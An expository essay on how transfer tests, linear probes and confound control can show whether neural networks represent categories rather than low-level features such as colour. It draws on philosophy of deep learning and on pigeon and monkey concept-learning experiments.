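# Testing whether neural networks represent categories beyond their low-level features

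## What it means to represent a category rather than its features

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts its many numerical weights in small steps until its outputs agree with answers that people have supplied. Such networks classify photographs, transcribe speech and write text, and on some tasks they match or exceed human accuracy. But accuracy alone doesn't show what a network has learned. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites an image classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which gives the right answers as long as snow and wolves appear together.

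Transfer tests try to distinguish a network that has learned a category from one that has learned something that usually accompanies it. After training, a researcher changes the examples, features or setting and checks whether the network's internal activity still marks the category. Here, a category is a class of inputs, such as squares, true statements or pairs of identical shapes, whose membership the experimenter defines independently of any one surface feature. A low-level feature is a property that can be read from the input with little processing, such as a colour, a texture, the length of a sentence or the presence of a word. Many of the tests come from research on animals, which divides concepts into three kinds.

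### A network trained on red squares and blue circles

Suppose a researcher trains a network to label 8,000 small pictures as "square" or "circle". Half of them show a square and half a circle, in varying sizes and positions. Every square is red and every circle is blue. After training, the network makes no mistakes, but this doesn't show that it has learned to tell the shapes apart, because it could get every answer right from color alone.

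The picture enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network consists of layers of simple units, usually an input layer that receives the data, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that produces the response (Millière, 2024, *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*). Each unit multiplies the activity of units in the layer below by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In the example, the output layer has two units, one for each answer.

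If a hidden layer has 100 units, each picture produces 100 numbers there. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 100 axes, one per unit, and that point is the picture's representation in the layer. The word means less here than it does in philosophy, where a representation stands for something. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) separates this relational sense from the functional sense in which researchers speak of activity patterns in networks and brains. Showing that a pattern correlates with squares is not enough to show that it stands for them.

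To find out what a layer contains, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the representation as its input while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activities h₁ to h₁₀₀,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₀h₁₀₀ + b,

and answers "square" if the score is above zero and "circle" if it is below. Geometrically, it divides the space with a single flat boundary. The restriction is deliberate. A more powerful classifier could work out the shape for itself from whatever information the layer passes on, and its success would then show little about the network.

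Researchers need to test both the network and the probe on pictures that neither was trained on, since either could have memorised the training set. The standard method is a training/test split, such as training on 8,000 of 10,000 pictures and measuring accuracy on the other 2,000. In the example, this does not rule out reliance on colour, because the 2,000 held-out pictures also contain only red squares and blue circles. A network that compares the amount of red with the amount of blue and ignores shape scores 100%. Colour is a confound, a feature that goes with the category in the data and could explain the result without it. Colour and shape are also aliased, meaning that they correspond to the same labels in every training picture, so the training data cannot be used to distinguish them either.

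A blue square could show whether the network relies on colour. It is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a source that differs from the training data in a stated way, here in how colour and shape are paired. If the network answers "circle", it is following colour. If it answers "square", colour does not decide its answer, and the researcher still has to find out what does. In 2023, cognitive psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a similar criticism of a much larger body of research. According to the post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), they found the evidence that networks recognise objects in a human way remarkably weak and called for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. The 2,000 held-out pictures are not a severe test of the claim that the network has learned shape.

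### Three strengths of the claim

"The network represents squares" can mean that the category is readable, that it has a common code, or that the network uses it.

Readability is the weakest criterion. It requires only that a probe trained on the representations of some pictures correctly identifies the shape in others, in a set where colour does not predict shape. The pixels already contain all the information about shape, so a layer that passes most of it along may allow a probe to recover the shape even if no later layer uses that information.

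A common code requires that the same pattern marks squares whatever their colour, size or position. Shape can be readable from a layer that has no common code for it. Suppose a layer has four units, each active for only one kind of picture: red squares, blue squares, red circles or blue circles. A linear probe trained on all four kinds can separate squares from circles by giving positive weight to the two square units and negative weight to the two circle units. If the probe is instead trained only on red pictures, with all weights starting at zero, the units for blue shapes stay inactive and their weights never change. Blue squares and blue circles then receive the same score, so the probe performs at chance on them. The layer contains the information about shape, but its codes for red squares and blue squares are unrelated.

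A network uses its representation of a category only if its output depends on that representation. A layer might hold a perfect common code for shape while the output units rely only on colour. The only direct test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the representation and observes the output.

The three do not form a strict order. The network with four separate units could still use shape if its output unit for "square" added the activity of the two square units. A result about one layer and one strength therefore does not apply to the others without further argument. Millière's survey describes a case where two of the three occur together. Researchers have decoded syntactic features from language models with linear methods and have also manipulated those features with predictable effects on behaviour.

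Freiesleben defines representation by two conditions. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept (coactivation), and if removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). Coactivation is close to readability, and functional role is the same as use. The definition does not require a common code, because a "part" may be a composite, and the red-square unit and the blue-square unit together would satisfy both conditions.

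### Is a category only a more complicated feature?

One objection to distinguishing categories from features is that a trained network is just a fixed mathematical function from inputs to outputs. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from this deflationary view, on which deep networks are "nothing but parametrized functions" that an algorithm has fitted to data. Suppose a network sorts squares from circles without error, whatever their colour. It then computes some function g of the pixels, with g(x) = 1 for squares and g(x) = 0 for circles. But average redness is also a function of the pixels, and the only difference seems to be that the formula for g is longer. On this view, a network that "has the category" is also responding to a feature, and no experiment could show otherwise.

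The objection's premise is true, and a defender of transfer tests has to accept it. The objection refutes the idea of a category beyond all features, but not the narrower claim that the network's code for squares depends on something other than colour, size and position. That claim can be tested with a set of pictures in which, at every combination of colour, size and position, half are squares and half are circles. A rule that uses only these three features must give the same answer for all pictures that share a combination, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. If a probe scores 90% on a large set of this kind, the representation contains something other than those three features.

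Low-level features have to be balanced across the categories in combination as well as individually. Suppose the squares are large and red or small and blue, and the circles are large and blue or small and red. Neither size nor colour alone predicts shape, but the two together predict it perfectly.

Physicists draw the same kind of relative distinction. In Boge's discussion of particle physics, a low-level feature is a quantity such as a particle's momentum perpendicular to the beam, which physicists reconstruct from detector signals. A higher-level feature is a function, typically non-linear, of lower-level ones. An example is the mass m of a particle that has decayed, which follows from the total energy E and total momentum p of the decay products by m² = E² − p², with the speed of light set to 1. The mass separates signal from background much more clearly than the measured quantities it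 is computed from.

Boge also reports an experiment in which Chang and colleagues removed specific features from the data to test whether a network relied on them. They trained the network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, and reweighted the data so that the distribution of the reconstructed mass was flat and carried no information. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, where the particle interacted unequally with electrons and positrons, it still did somewhat better than guessing, which meant it was also using something other than mass. The researchers could identify what that was only by also flattening a second variable, which tracks the different angles at which electrons and positrons scatter. The network's performance then fell to guesswork.

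Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), defines abstraction relative to a range of classification tasks. One format of representation is more abstract than another if it better tolerates the variation that a classifier must overcome to succeed at those tasks. Computer-vision researchers call this nuisance variation, such as changes in size, position or angle that alter the pixels but not the category. Abstraction therefore comes in degrees and along several dimensions, and a layer can be abstract with respect to position but not at all with respect to colour.

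### Features that nobody listed

This reply is limited because a test rules out only the features on its list. Suppose the red-square network passes a test with blue squares and red circles. It could still be responding to area. If each shape fills a box of width a, the square has area a² and the circle has area πa²/4, which is about 21% smaller. Varying the width of the box does not remove this difference. The network could also be responding to corners, or to the presence of only horizontal and vertical edges in an upright square. Area is plainly an alternative to the category, but whether corners and edges are alternatives or part of what makes something a square depends on what the experimenter meant by "square".

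Disagreements about what networks prefer can also depend on which features are on the list. Buckner cites evidence that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, favour shape over colour when they categorise objects, as children do. Freiesleben cites other research in which networks rely more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local than on global shape. These findings are compatible. If the list included colour but not texture, a researcher would conclude from the test that the network had learned shape.

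Features that people do not notice are the harder cases. Freiesleben sorts the features that a network could use to distinguish sweaters from shoes. Some define the classes, such as overall shape. Others are likely cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, or likely cues that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters. Still others are spurious features peculiar to the dataset, such as a background. Evidence for the cues that people do not use comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that change a network's answer. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers add noise too faint for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues traced this vulnerability to features that predict the right class in ordinary photographs, including photographs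 the network was not trained on, but that tiny changes can destroy.

Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, suspects that treating such features as a defect reflects a human-centred bias. If a texture predicts the class reliably and people miss it only because their eyesight is too coarse, it is hard to explain why intelligence should require ignoring it. This is a fair point about how to score intelligence, but it does not support the claim that a network represents squares. The experimenter has fixed what a square is, and a texture that accompanies squares in every available photograph is still a different property, since a sufficiently unusual picture could show one without the other.

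Probes do not easily solve this problem, because they need labels that people supply. Freiesleben raises this point about concept activation vectors, a technique that fits a linear classifier to a layer's activity and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the "concept". If basketballs are the only orange objects in the example set, the direction labelled "basketball" may represent the color orange. Researchers also cannot use the technique to look for a feature unless they can collect examples of it.

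### Do networks have concepts?

Philosophers disagree about how to describe a network that does well on such tests. Buckner is the most favourable of the three considered here, and he bases his case on how convolutional networks work. Some units in these networks are filters that each respond to one local pattern, such as a vertical edge, and the network applies the same filter at every position in the picture. Pooling units then pass on the strongest response among neighbouring filter units, so the next layer receives only the edge's approximate position. Further layers build angles from edges and figures from angles, and each stage removes some nuisance variation. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

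Buckner presents his account as an answer to an old puzzle. John Locke held that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed the notion of such an image in the mind. On Buckner's reading, the general idea is a region in a space of representations, not an image, and the network's layers move triangles of every kind into that region. At the pixels, the regions for different categories are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper, and successive layers unfold them until a flat boundary can separate them. This also explains why linear probes are informative. If a flat boundary separates two categories at a late layer and none separated them at the pixels, then the layers in between made them separable.

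A network can unfold categories without losing information about nuisance variables. Buckner cites an analysis by Hong and colleagues which found this information most accessible in the deepest layers. So a layer could have a common code for squares from which their colour can also be read.

Pooling gives a network some tolerance to position from the start, but it has to learn tolerance to colour, and it learns to disregard whatever varies within a category. In the red-square network's training pictures, colour never varies within a category, so nothing in training teaches the network to disregard it. Buckner's mechanism explains how a network can arrive at a common code, but whether a given network has done so must be tested by experiment. He also limits his claim to "category representations". He does not argue that networks have concepts in the stricter philosophical sense, which requires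 objective standards of correctness and agreement between thinkers, or that filters and pooling would suffice for categories such as number or logical validity.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that they probably do not store human concepts in single units. He bases the first conclusion partly on transfer learning, the practice of adapting a trained network to a related task with little new data. Transfer learning works well, so the network cannot have learned only the quirks of its first dataset. But it could still have learned only cues that the two datasets share, and Freiesleben grants that the reusable features might all be ones that people do not use. The case for human concepts therefore depends on the evidence from concept activation vectors, which suggests that some human concepts matter to a network's predictions.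 That evidence is also subject to the basketball problem.

The case against single units is stronger because it is quantitative. Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that activate a unit with the regions that people marked as showing some object. They measured overlap as the area common to both regions divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben points out that they counted a unit as a detector at an overlap of just 4%, that their best examples reached only about 30%, and that up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". When the same group removed units in a later study, accuracy on the affected class fell by around 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. These results are evidence against schemes that match each concept to a single unit, but a pattern across many units could still represent the category, and a probe looks for such patterns.

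Boge accepts that networks develop something that works like a concept, but he denies that it is a concept. He calls it a functional concept proxy and defines it relative to a set of tasks T. The proxy plays the same causal role in every task in T that a concept would play in a person's or an animal's thinking, but it does not play that role in at least one task outside T. The definition is deliberately broad. When a referee asked whether an automatic door has a proxy for "person", Boge answered that it presumably does, because its designers put one there. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies by themselves.

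Boge withholds the word "concept" because he follows Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who hold that a creature has the concept of a colour only if it also has the concept of a contrasting colour and of at least two further properties, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours. The red-square network was never shown a red circle, so its training never called for combining properties. Boge's own evidence comes from a network that generates pictures of scenes. Bau and colleagues identified units in it that produced trees, and when those units were switched off the trees disappeared, which suggests that the units functioned as a concept. Other units in such networks produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. No person would link "bed" with "greyish-violet smudge", so Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between sets of pixels, with no meaning attached to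 any of them.

A defender could say that the network has learned one more concept, the smudge. Boge thinks this stretches the word "concept" too far, since the correlations explain the behaviour equally well. But the smudges are weaker evidence than he suggests. They show that the network learned something useless alongside trees and beds, but not that its code for beds varies with the colour of the bedspread, or that the network makes no use of that code. A transfer test can examine both possibilities.

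In the running example, Boge's definition has the odd consequence that a bare colour detector can count as a functional proxy for "square". Suppose T contains only the task of sorting red squares from blue circles. The detector then does everything in T that the concept of a square would do, although it fails on a blue square, which lies outside T. The difference between a confound and a proxy therefore depends on how wide the set of tasks is, so anyone who credits a network with either has to state which tasks it has passed.

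## Transfer tests in animal research

Animal psychologists were trying to distinguish categories from the features that accompany them decades before anyone trained a neural network on photographs. Because pigeons can't explain their choices, researchers had to infer what the birds had learned from their responses to new pictures. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a slide showed people, and the birds also sorted new slides correctly. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable extended the experiment to trees, bodies of water and one particular woman.

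### Pigeons that sorted photographs

Eleven hungry pigeons each took part in one of the three experiments. In each session, a bird saw 80 slides for about 30 seconds each, and roughly half showed an example of the category being tested. In the tree experiment, pecking during a slide with a tree produced food at irregular intervals, while pecking during any other slide produced nothing and could delay the next slide. Because the arrival of food revealed that a slide belonged to the category, the researchers counted only the pecks that came before it.

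The tree experiment used 1,840 photographs, which showed trees in all four seasons, near and far, whole and partly hidden. The slides without trees included celery and a vine climbing a cement wall. In the water experiment, many of the slides without water had its shine, smoothness or blueness. After about 75 training sessions, each bird had ten sessions with only new slides. The researchers ranked the slides in a session by pecking rate and calculated

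p = U / (n₊ × n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of slides with and without the category. U counts the pairs, one slide of each sort, in which the bird pecked faster at the slide with the category. A bird that cannot tell the slides apart scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. With 40 slides of each sort there are 1,600 pairs, so p = 0.79 means that the bird ranked 1,264 of them correctly. The birds' median scores averaged 0.853 for trees and 0.790 for both water and the woman, about the same level as in training sessions that mixed old and new slides.

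Memory for individual slides cannot explain this result, but a confound could. The researchers tried to match the two sets of slides in everything except the category, but they could judge this only by eye. Any difference in texture or layout that they missed would also have been present in the new slides. Herbranson (2017) likewise notes that, with realistic photographs in general, it is not always clear what a successful animal has learned.

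Remembering the training pictures can also help an animal classify new ones. In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) describe experiments in which pigeons pecked one of four keys to report a cat, a flower, a car or a chair, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on ten pictures per category, the birds were right on 81% of the old pictures and 64% of the new ones. In another experiment, accuracy on new pictures was 27% after training on one example per category, 45% after four and 62% after twelve. Zentall and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because a new picture is more likely to resemble a remembered one when the birds remember more pictures, though more examples may also have helped the birds form a better category.

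### Perceptual, associative and abstract concepts

Whether relying on resemblance is evidence that an animal lacks a concept depends on the kind of concept. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (2007), distinguish three kinds. The members of a perceptual concept, such as trees, look alike, and the animal extends a trained response to whatever looks similar, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. The members of an associative concept may look nothing alike but share a response or an outcome. An abstract concept is a relation between items, such as "same" or "different", and an animal that has learned it can apply it to items it has never seen.

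To test for an associative concept, researchers give familiar items a new consequence. In an experiment by Urcuioli and colleagues, which Zentall and colleagues report, pigeons learned to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or vertical lines, and a dot after seeing either a green light or horizontal lines. They then learned to choose blue after red and white after green. When the researchers showed the lines with blue and white as the choices, most of the birds treated vertical lines like red and horizontal lines like green. Vertical lines do not look like a red light, so the birds must have connected the two through the circle. The vertical lines may have made the birds expect the circle, which they had linked to blue while learning to choose blue after red.

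Animals apply a perceptual concept to new items based on their similarity to old ones. In tests of an abstract concept, this similarity is a confound, because a pigeon may respond "same" to two new apples because they resemble two old apples, without using the relation between the new ones. Katz and colleagues therefore set three criteria for an abstract concept.

**Transfer items must be new to the animal and unlike the training items.** An animal has a reward history with any item it has met before, and an item that resembles a trained one can produce the trained response by stimulus generalisation. A test trial also should not combine a new item with an old one, because the old item may influence the answer.

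**Researchers should avoid repeating transfer items.** Animals can learn the right response to a test item within a few trials, so a high average over many repetitions may reflect learning during the test. If researchers have too few items to avoid repetition, they should report performance on the first trial with each item or show statistically that performance stayed stable across repetitions.

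**Accuracy on new items (transfer) must equal accuracy on training items (baseline).** Suppose an animal scores 90% on training items and 70% on new ones, where chance is 50%. It might use the relation on half the new trials, with 90% accuracy, and guess on the rest, which gives ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%. But an animal that never uses the relation could also score 70% if the new items resemble the old ones closely enough. Because the score is consistent with both explanations, Katz and colleagues regard partial transfer as encouraging but inconclusive.

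Equal accuracy is not sufficient either. The red-square network meets the criteria for repetition and accuracy with its held-out pictures, and it fails only because those pictures are too similar to the training set. The result of a transfer test therefore depends heavily on what counts as dissimilar.

A display can also contain a confound that remains when the items are new. Young and Wasserman trained pigeons to distinguish arrays of 16 identical icons from arrays of 16 different ones. The birds could have used entropy, a measure of variety, which is 0 bits for 16 identical icons and log₂ 16 = 4 bits for 16 different ones. Two different icons have an entropy of only 1 bit, so a bird that responds "different" only above 2 bits, for example, should respond "same" to them. In follow-up experiments with two icons, pigeons either responded "same" or performed at chance. Katz and colleagues conclude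 that a test of sameness should use two items, the simplest case to which the relation applies.

### From 8 training items to 1,024

Katz, Wright and their co-workers varied the number of examples they gave capuchin monkeys, rhesus monkeys and pigeons to find out how many an animal needs to learn sameness from pairs. Each animal saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. The correct response was to touch or peck the lower picture if the pictures were the same and the rectangle if they differed.

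Training began with 8 pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, 8 of them same and 56 different. Each session had 50 same trials and 50 different trials, so an animal could not score above chance by always choosing the rectangle. Once an animal reached the required accuracy, the researchers gave it a transfer test with new pictures. They then enlarged the training set to 16, 32, 64 and 128 pictures, and for pigeons also to 256, 512 and 1,024, repeating the test after every enlargement except the first. Each test lasted six sessions, with 90 training trials and 10 transfer trials per session, and every new picture appeared only once.

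Transfer improved as the training set grew, and equalled baseline by 128 pictures in both species of monkey and by 256 in pigeons. But the animals with larger sets had also received more training and more tests, and either could have caused the improvement. The researchers therefore kept other pigeons and one rhesus monkey on the original 8 pictures for an equivalent period and tested them at the same points. These pigeons never transferred, and neither did another group that took only one test, at the end. The control monkey improved on its second and third tests and then fell to chance on the fourth, which is hard to interpret from a single animal.

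Larger sets may still have helped by making a new picture more likely to resemble an old one, as with the cats and chairs. To check this, the researchers asked people to rate how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures. The ratings had little or no correlation with the animals' success, which counts against stimulus generalisation as the explanation. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this argument works only if humans, monkeys and pigeons perceive the pictures in the same way.

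The set-size results make it hard to conclude anything from a failed transfer test. A researcher who tested pigeons only after training on 8 pictures would have found no transfer and might have concluded that pigeons cannot learn sameness. Katz and colleagues think that earlier claims of this kind probably arose from small training sets. They recommend varying the procedure before attributing a failure to the animal, and the same caution applies to vision networks that fail tests of sameness.

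### What an animal learns when transfer fails

An animal that does well on trained items but fails with new ones has still learned something. Wright found a way to identify what it has learned, using a task called matching-to-sample. A pigeon sees a sample picture and two comparison pictures, and it receives food for pecking the comparison that matches the sample. A bird without the matching concept could memorise each whole display or learn an if-then rule for each sample, such as "if duck, choose duck". Carter and Werner had argued for if-then rules in 1978, but according to Katz and colleagues there was very little evidence for either possibility.

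Wright used three cartoons: an apple, a duck and grapes. There are three possible samples, two possible wrong choices for each, and two positions for the correct choice, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 displays. He trained each pigeon on six of them and kept the other six for testing. Within each half, he balanced how often each cartoon served as the sample, and how often it appeared in each position as the correct or incorrect choice. He also tested the birds on new cartoons. The three ways of solving the task predict different patterns of success:

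| What the pigeon has learned | Six trained displays | Six untrained displays of the same cartoons | Displays of new cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole displays | succeeds | fails | fails |
| If-then rules | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| The matching relation | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The outcome depended on how often a bird had to peck the sample before it could choose. Pigeons that pecked it once or not at all failed on the untrained displays, even though they knew every cartoon in them, so they had memorised whole displays. Pigeons that pecked it 20 times were as accurate with new cartoons as with the trained ones. They had learned the relation from only three items, so a large training set is not always necessary. A test with new cartoons alone would have shown which birds had failed, but not whether those birds had memorised whole displays or learned if-then rules.

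### A vision network as a yardstick for pigeons

For perceptual categories, researchers also want to know how far the information that an animal uses is removed from the raw image. Guest and Love (2019), in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, estimated this with a convolutional network that had already learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They kept the network fixed and connected one layer at a time to a simple model of category learning. The model stores each training picture as a pattern of activity in that layer and compares every new picture with the stored ones. In its simplest form, for two categories A and B,

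P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B)),

where S(A) is the summed similarity of the new picture to all stored members of A. The similarity of two pictures is the correlation between their activity patterns, plus 1 to avoid negative values.

The choice of layer affects which objects the model treats as similar. When Guest and Love tested which of two objects better matched a third, the model matched by colour at early layers and by shape at later layers. They could then look for the layer at which the model behaves most like a given animal.

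They applied this method to pigeons that had learned to tell normal heart scans from abnormal ones as accurately as expert technicians. On new scans, birds trained and tested in colour did best, followed by birds trained and tested in greyscale, then birds trained in colour and tested in greyscale. The colours carry no extra information, because imaging software assigns one to each shade of grey. The model reproduced this order when it worked from the pixels or the lowest layers. As the damage increased, the model, like the pigeons, became more likely to classify a scan as abnormal.

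Guest and Love say that this supports the use of very low-level information but does not prove it. Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, so matching the observed order is modest evidence. The model's advantage for colour also comes partly from measuring similarity by correlation, which responds more to differences between colours than between greys. Another measure might have pointed to another layer. But the result makes it plausible that an animal can match experts on new images without forming an abstract representation of what the images show.

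### Why sorting might not show a concept

Even perfect sorting does not show how the animal does it. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. To recognise an X, an animal needs only some way to separate Xs from other things, such as detecting a property that happens to accompany Xs. Ants of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile in response to chemicals from decay. They will also carry off almost any object with oleic acid on it, including a live ant. In an ordinary nest, the acid and death are aliased, like colour and shape in the red-square pictures. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants recognise dead ants but do not recognise them as dead.

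People can change what they accept as evidence of death. Since the arrival of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they no longer take a missing pulse as proof. Allen and Hauser infer that people represent death separately from its signs, and they look for the same separation in animals. They find no evidence of it in Herrnstein's pigeons, which could have sorted slides by appearance alone, just as a person could learn to recognize an engine's distributor by its shape without knowing what it does. Their argument concerns categories that go beyond appearance, and they explicitly exclude "red" and "square", which are closer to perception. A network could therefore represent squares in every sense that matters for a transfer test without meeting their standard.

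Allen and Hauser also proposed two thought experiments. In one, researchers play a vervet monkey the recorded distress call of her dead infant. If she thought the infant was missing, she should search for it, so a mother who ignores the call may have registered that her infant is dead, or she may not have heard the call. In the other, researchers give an animal a drug that makes it appear dead, let it revive in front of its companions, and later drug it again and then drug a different animal. If the companions stop reacting to either animal as dead, they have revised what they take as evidence of death. Allen and Hauser admit that both experiments raise practical and ethical difficulties.

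Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, made error correction into a general criterion for attributing concepts. He holds that we can reasonably credit an organism with a concept of X if it systematically distinguishes some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learns to distinguish them better as a result. He argues that an organism can detect its own mistake only by comparing what it perceives with a standard that does not depend on that perception. He offers these conditions as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition of one, much as a victim's blood on someone's socks is good grounds for suspecting murder but is not part of the definition of murder.

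Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, objects that this proposal is conceptual, not empirical as Allen claims. Observation can establish whether an animal meets each condition, but not whether meeting them all amounts to having a concept. The comparison with murder fails because people already know what murder is but disagree about what an animal concept would be. For example, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature without language cannot have any concepts or beliefs, because it would also need the concepts of belief and truth. Evidence that an animal corrects its mistakes could not refute that view.

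The objection is correct about the word "concept", but error detection can still be tested for. It is also harder to establish than Parellada's example suggests. He argues that vervet monkeys appear to meet Allen's conditions, because the young sometimes give the wrong alarm call for a predator and improve with age. Improvement alone does not show that the young detected their own mistakes, since the reactions of other monkeys might have corrected them. Similarly, a network in ordinary training on labelled examples can improve without detecting any mistake itself, because its answers are compared with the labels outside the network.

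### What the tests assume about the subject

Transfer tests depend on three things that are true of animals but may not be true of networks: the researcher knows roughly what the animal has encountered before, the animal finds the same things similar that people do, and its senses already work.

Whether a test item is novel depends on what the subject has encountered before. Animal researchers control most, but not all, of what their subjects see in the laboratory. All of Herrnstein and colleagues' pigeons had taken part in similar experiments with other pictures, though this had no apparent effect on the results. If a network starts from random weights and trains on a fixed set of pictures, researchers know its complete history. But if it trains on text or images collected from the internet, they may be unable to rule out that the training data included a test item or a close copy.

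Researchers usually judge whether items are dissimilar by looking at them, which assumes that the subject's sense of similarity is like their own. Zentall and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some evidence for this assumption in pigeons. Birds that had to sort pictures into cats, flowers, cars and chairs reached 79% accuracy, while birds that had to sort the same pictures into four arbitrary groups reached only 44%, so the birds must already have seen the pictures in each human category as similar. Zentall and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that people and other animals have an innate standard of similarity and that natural selection had favoured standards that lead to successful predictions. A network's measure of similarity comes instead from its architecture and training, and can differ from one layer to the next. A network may therefore represent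 two pictures similarly when they look unrelated to a person, or represent two pictures very differently when they look identical, as with the panda and its altered copy.

A pigeon also starts an experiment with a visual system that has processed colours, edges and movement all its life, so it has to learn how to respond to a picture but not how to see it. Guest and Love build this assumption into their model by using a trained network to stand for a lifetime of visual experience, so that only the category model on top of it learns the new task. A network that starts from random weights has to learn both visual processing and the task from the same examples. If an input unit is always zero during training, the task provides no information about how to adjust the weights leading out of it. A test that then activates this unit sends a signal through untrained connections, which does not happen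 when a pigeon with normal sight sees a new colour.

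## Testing on new examples of the same kind

The simplest transfer test uses held-out exemplars, which are new examples from the same source as the training set, like the new slides that Herrnstein's pigeons sorted. This test guards against memorisation, which matters because linear probes can memorise a great deal.

### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

In a layer with d units, a linear probe has d weights and a constant b, so training can adjust d + 1 numbers. Suppose a researcher takes d + 1 pictures and labels each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The probe fits all the labels if, for every picture i with activities hᵢ₁ to hᵢd and label yᵢ,

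w₁hᵢ₁ + w₂hᵢ₂ + … + w_d hᵢd + b = yᵢ.

These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have exactly one solution if the points are in general position, meaning here that no single flat boundary passes through all of them. This holds for any labels, so the probe can fit all 2^(d+1) labellings, including meaningless ones.

With two units, for example, a straight line can separate three points under any of the eight possible labellings, unless the points all lie on one line. With four points, it fails on some labellings, such as a square whose opposite corners share a label and whose adjacent corners differ, but it can still separate 14 of the 16. The capacity to memorise therefore declines gradually as the number of points rises beyond d + 1.

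Real layers often have far more units than the researcher has labelled examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Each probe learned from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it, and all 148 classified every one of their training pictures correctly. With so many units, the probes could have done this even if the 100 labels had been assigned at random.

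When labels are assigned by coin toss, a new picture's label is independent of anything the probe has learned, so the probe's expected accuracy on new pictures is 50%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested each probe on 200 new pictures. The standard deviation of a guesser's score on that many pictures is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a guesser would score above 57% only about one time in fifty. Their probes averaged 81%, which means the probes had learned something that the new pictures share with the training pictures. Control tasks, which also use random labels, measure how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself.

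### The same cats and dogs, or different ones

How much a held-out test can rule out depends on what is new in it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain this for decoders, which are probes trained on recordings of brain activity. The brain's response to a picture varies from one viewing to the next, so a researcher can test a decoder on new recordings without using new pictures. A decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one of a dog should succeed on new recordings from any visual region, and even from the retina, because the two photographs produce different patterns of light.

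To find out whether a region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder on cats and dogs it was not trained on. Adding more photographs does not help if the same ones are used for training and testing, because the decoder has a weight for every response channel and can memorise the larger set too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect the retina to fail the test with new animals, because its patterns for the two categories are too entangled to separate.

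A trained network normally produces exactly the same activity each time it receives the same picture, so repeating the measurement would show nothing. The nearest equivalent to repeating it is testing on near copies, such as a mirror image or the next frame of a video. If a researcher divides video frames at random into training and test sets, almost every test frame will have a near copy in the training set, so all the frames of one animal have to go into the same set. Ordinary image collections have a similar problem. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that every dataset it examined had some images in both its training and test sets.

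Imperfect accuracy is easier to interpret in a network than in a brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when a brain decoder does better than chance but makes many errors, the errors may come from noisy or incomplete recordings. A researcher can record every unit of a network without noise, so an accuracy of 81% means the probe's boundary puts 19% of the test pictures on the wrong side. Another boundary might still do better, since 100 training pictures may be too few to find the best one.

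Even perfect accuracy on new cats and dogs would not show which features separate them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention the shapes of the ears and eyes, and suggest testing the decoder on artificial pictures that contain only some of the distinguishing features.

### New examples carry the old confounds

Features outside the animal may also separate the categories. Suppose half of a set of photographs show a horse, and grass appears in 85% of those and 15% of the rest. A probe that detects only grass is right 85% of the time, both in training and on new photographs from the same source. In general, if a feature agrees with the category in a proportion q of cases, a probe that reads only this feature has an expected accuracy of q on both the training examples and new ones of the same kind. For the red squares and blue circles, q is 1.

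A researcher who has measured q can use it as a benchmark. A probe that reliably scores above q must use something besides the confounding feature, while a lower score could come from that feature alone. But this works only for confounds the researcher has listed, and a combination of them may have a higher q than any one alone.

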